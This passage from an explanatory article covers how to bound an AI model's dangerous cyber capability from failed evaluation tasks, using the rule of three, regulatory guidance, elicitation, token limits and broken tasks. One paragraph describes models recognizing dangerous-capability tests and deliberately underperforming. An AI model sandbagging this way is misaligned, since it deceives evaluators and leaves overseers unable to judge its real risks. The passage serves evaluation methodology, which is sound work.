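OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. This claim is weaker than saying that Astra had those capabilities, and it requires less evidence. If a policy requires safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a capability, having too few tasks leads to extra caution rather than false reassurance.

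### Official guidance

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators' guidance tells companies to use the rule of three when a side effect did not appear in trials. The rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group, but the limits are weaker for smaller subgroups, just as they are for each type of attack in Google DeepMind's 13 challenges.

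Guidance for AI is less developed. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and sets no minimum number of tasks or runs. A fixed minimum would probably be a mistake, since 20 tasks are plenty for some claims and far too few for others. A rule like the one for drugs would be more useful. It would require a developer that reports no successes on N tasks to also report the upper bound on the success rate for new tasks, which is about 3/N.

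### Failures caused by the test itself

All these bounds apply to the model as the evaluator ran it. If the setup prevents the model from using an ability, it may do so on every task and in every run. Adding tasks or runs would then only make the false conclusion that the model lacks the ability look more certain.

One cause is weak *elicitation*, when the evaluator's prompts, tools or supporting software fail to bring out what the model can do. METR guards against this by first trying each model on a small development set, where staff choose the supporting software and fix failures unrelated to ability. Success on easier tasks is also a useful check. Gemini 3 Pro's 11 successes on single-step challenges show that its setup didn't block cyber skills in general, though it might still have been poor for long attacks.

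A token budget can have the same effect. If a model needs 150 million tokens to finish a task and the evaluator stops it at 100 million, it will fail every run. AISI saw signs of this problem when Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at its token limit. METR therefore checks whether each model had enough tokens before it accepts the results.

A model may also fail on purpose. If it recognizes a test of dangerous abilities and underperforms, its failures are no longer independent, because one decision can produce all of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Evaluators can search for prompts that bring out a behavior, or train the model to show it. Jones and colleagues warn that evaluators can miss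 a behavior if they search in the wrong place.

Broken tasks make a model look safer than it is. If nobody could solve 5 of the 20 tasks in the earlier example, only 15 failures are informative, and the bound for new tasks rises from 14% to 18%. Adding tasks from the same faulty source would add more meaningless failures. A person or another model has to solve each task first to show that it can be solved.

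These errors can have a large effect. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the setup would hide the ability completely if it existed. Even after unlimited failures, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. Halving the chance that the setup hides the ability would lower this to about 5%, but no number of extra tasks or runs could.
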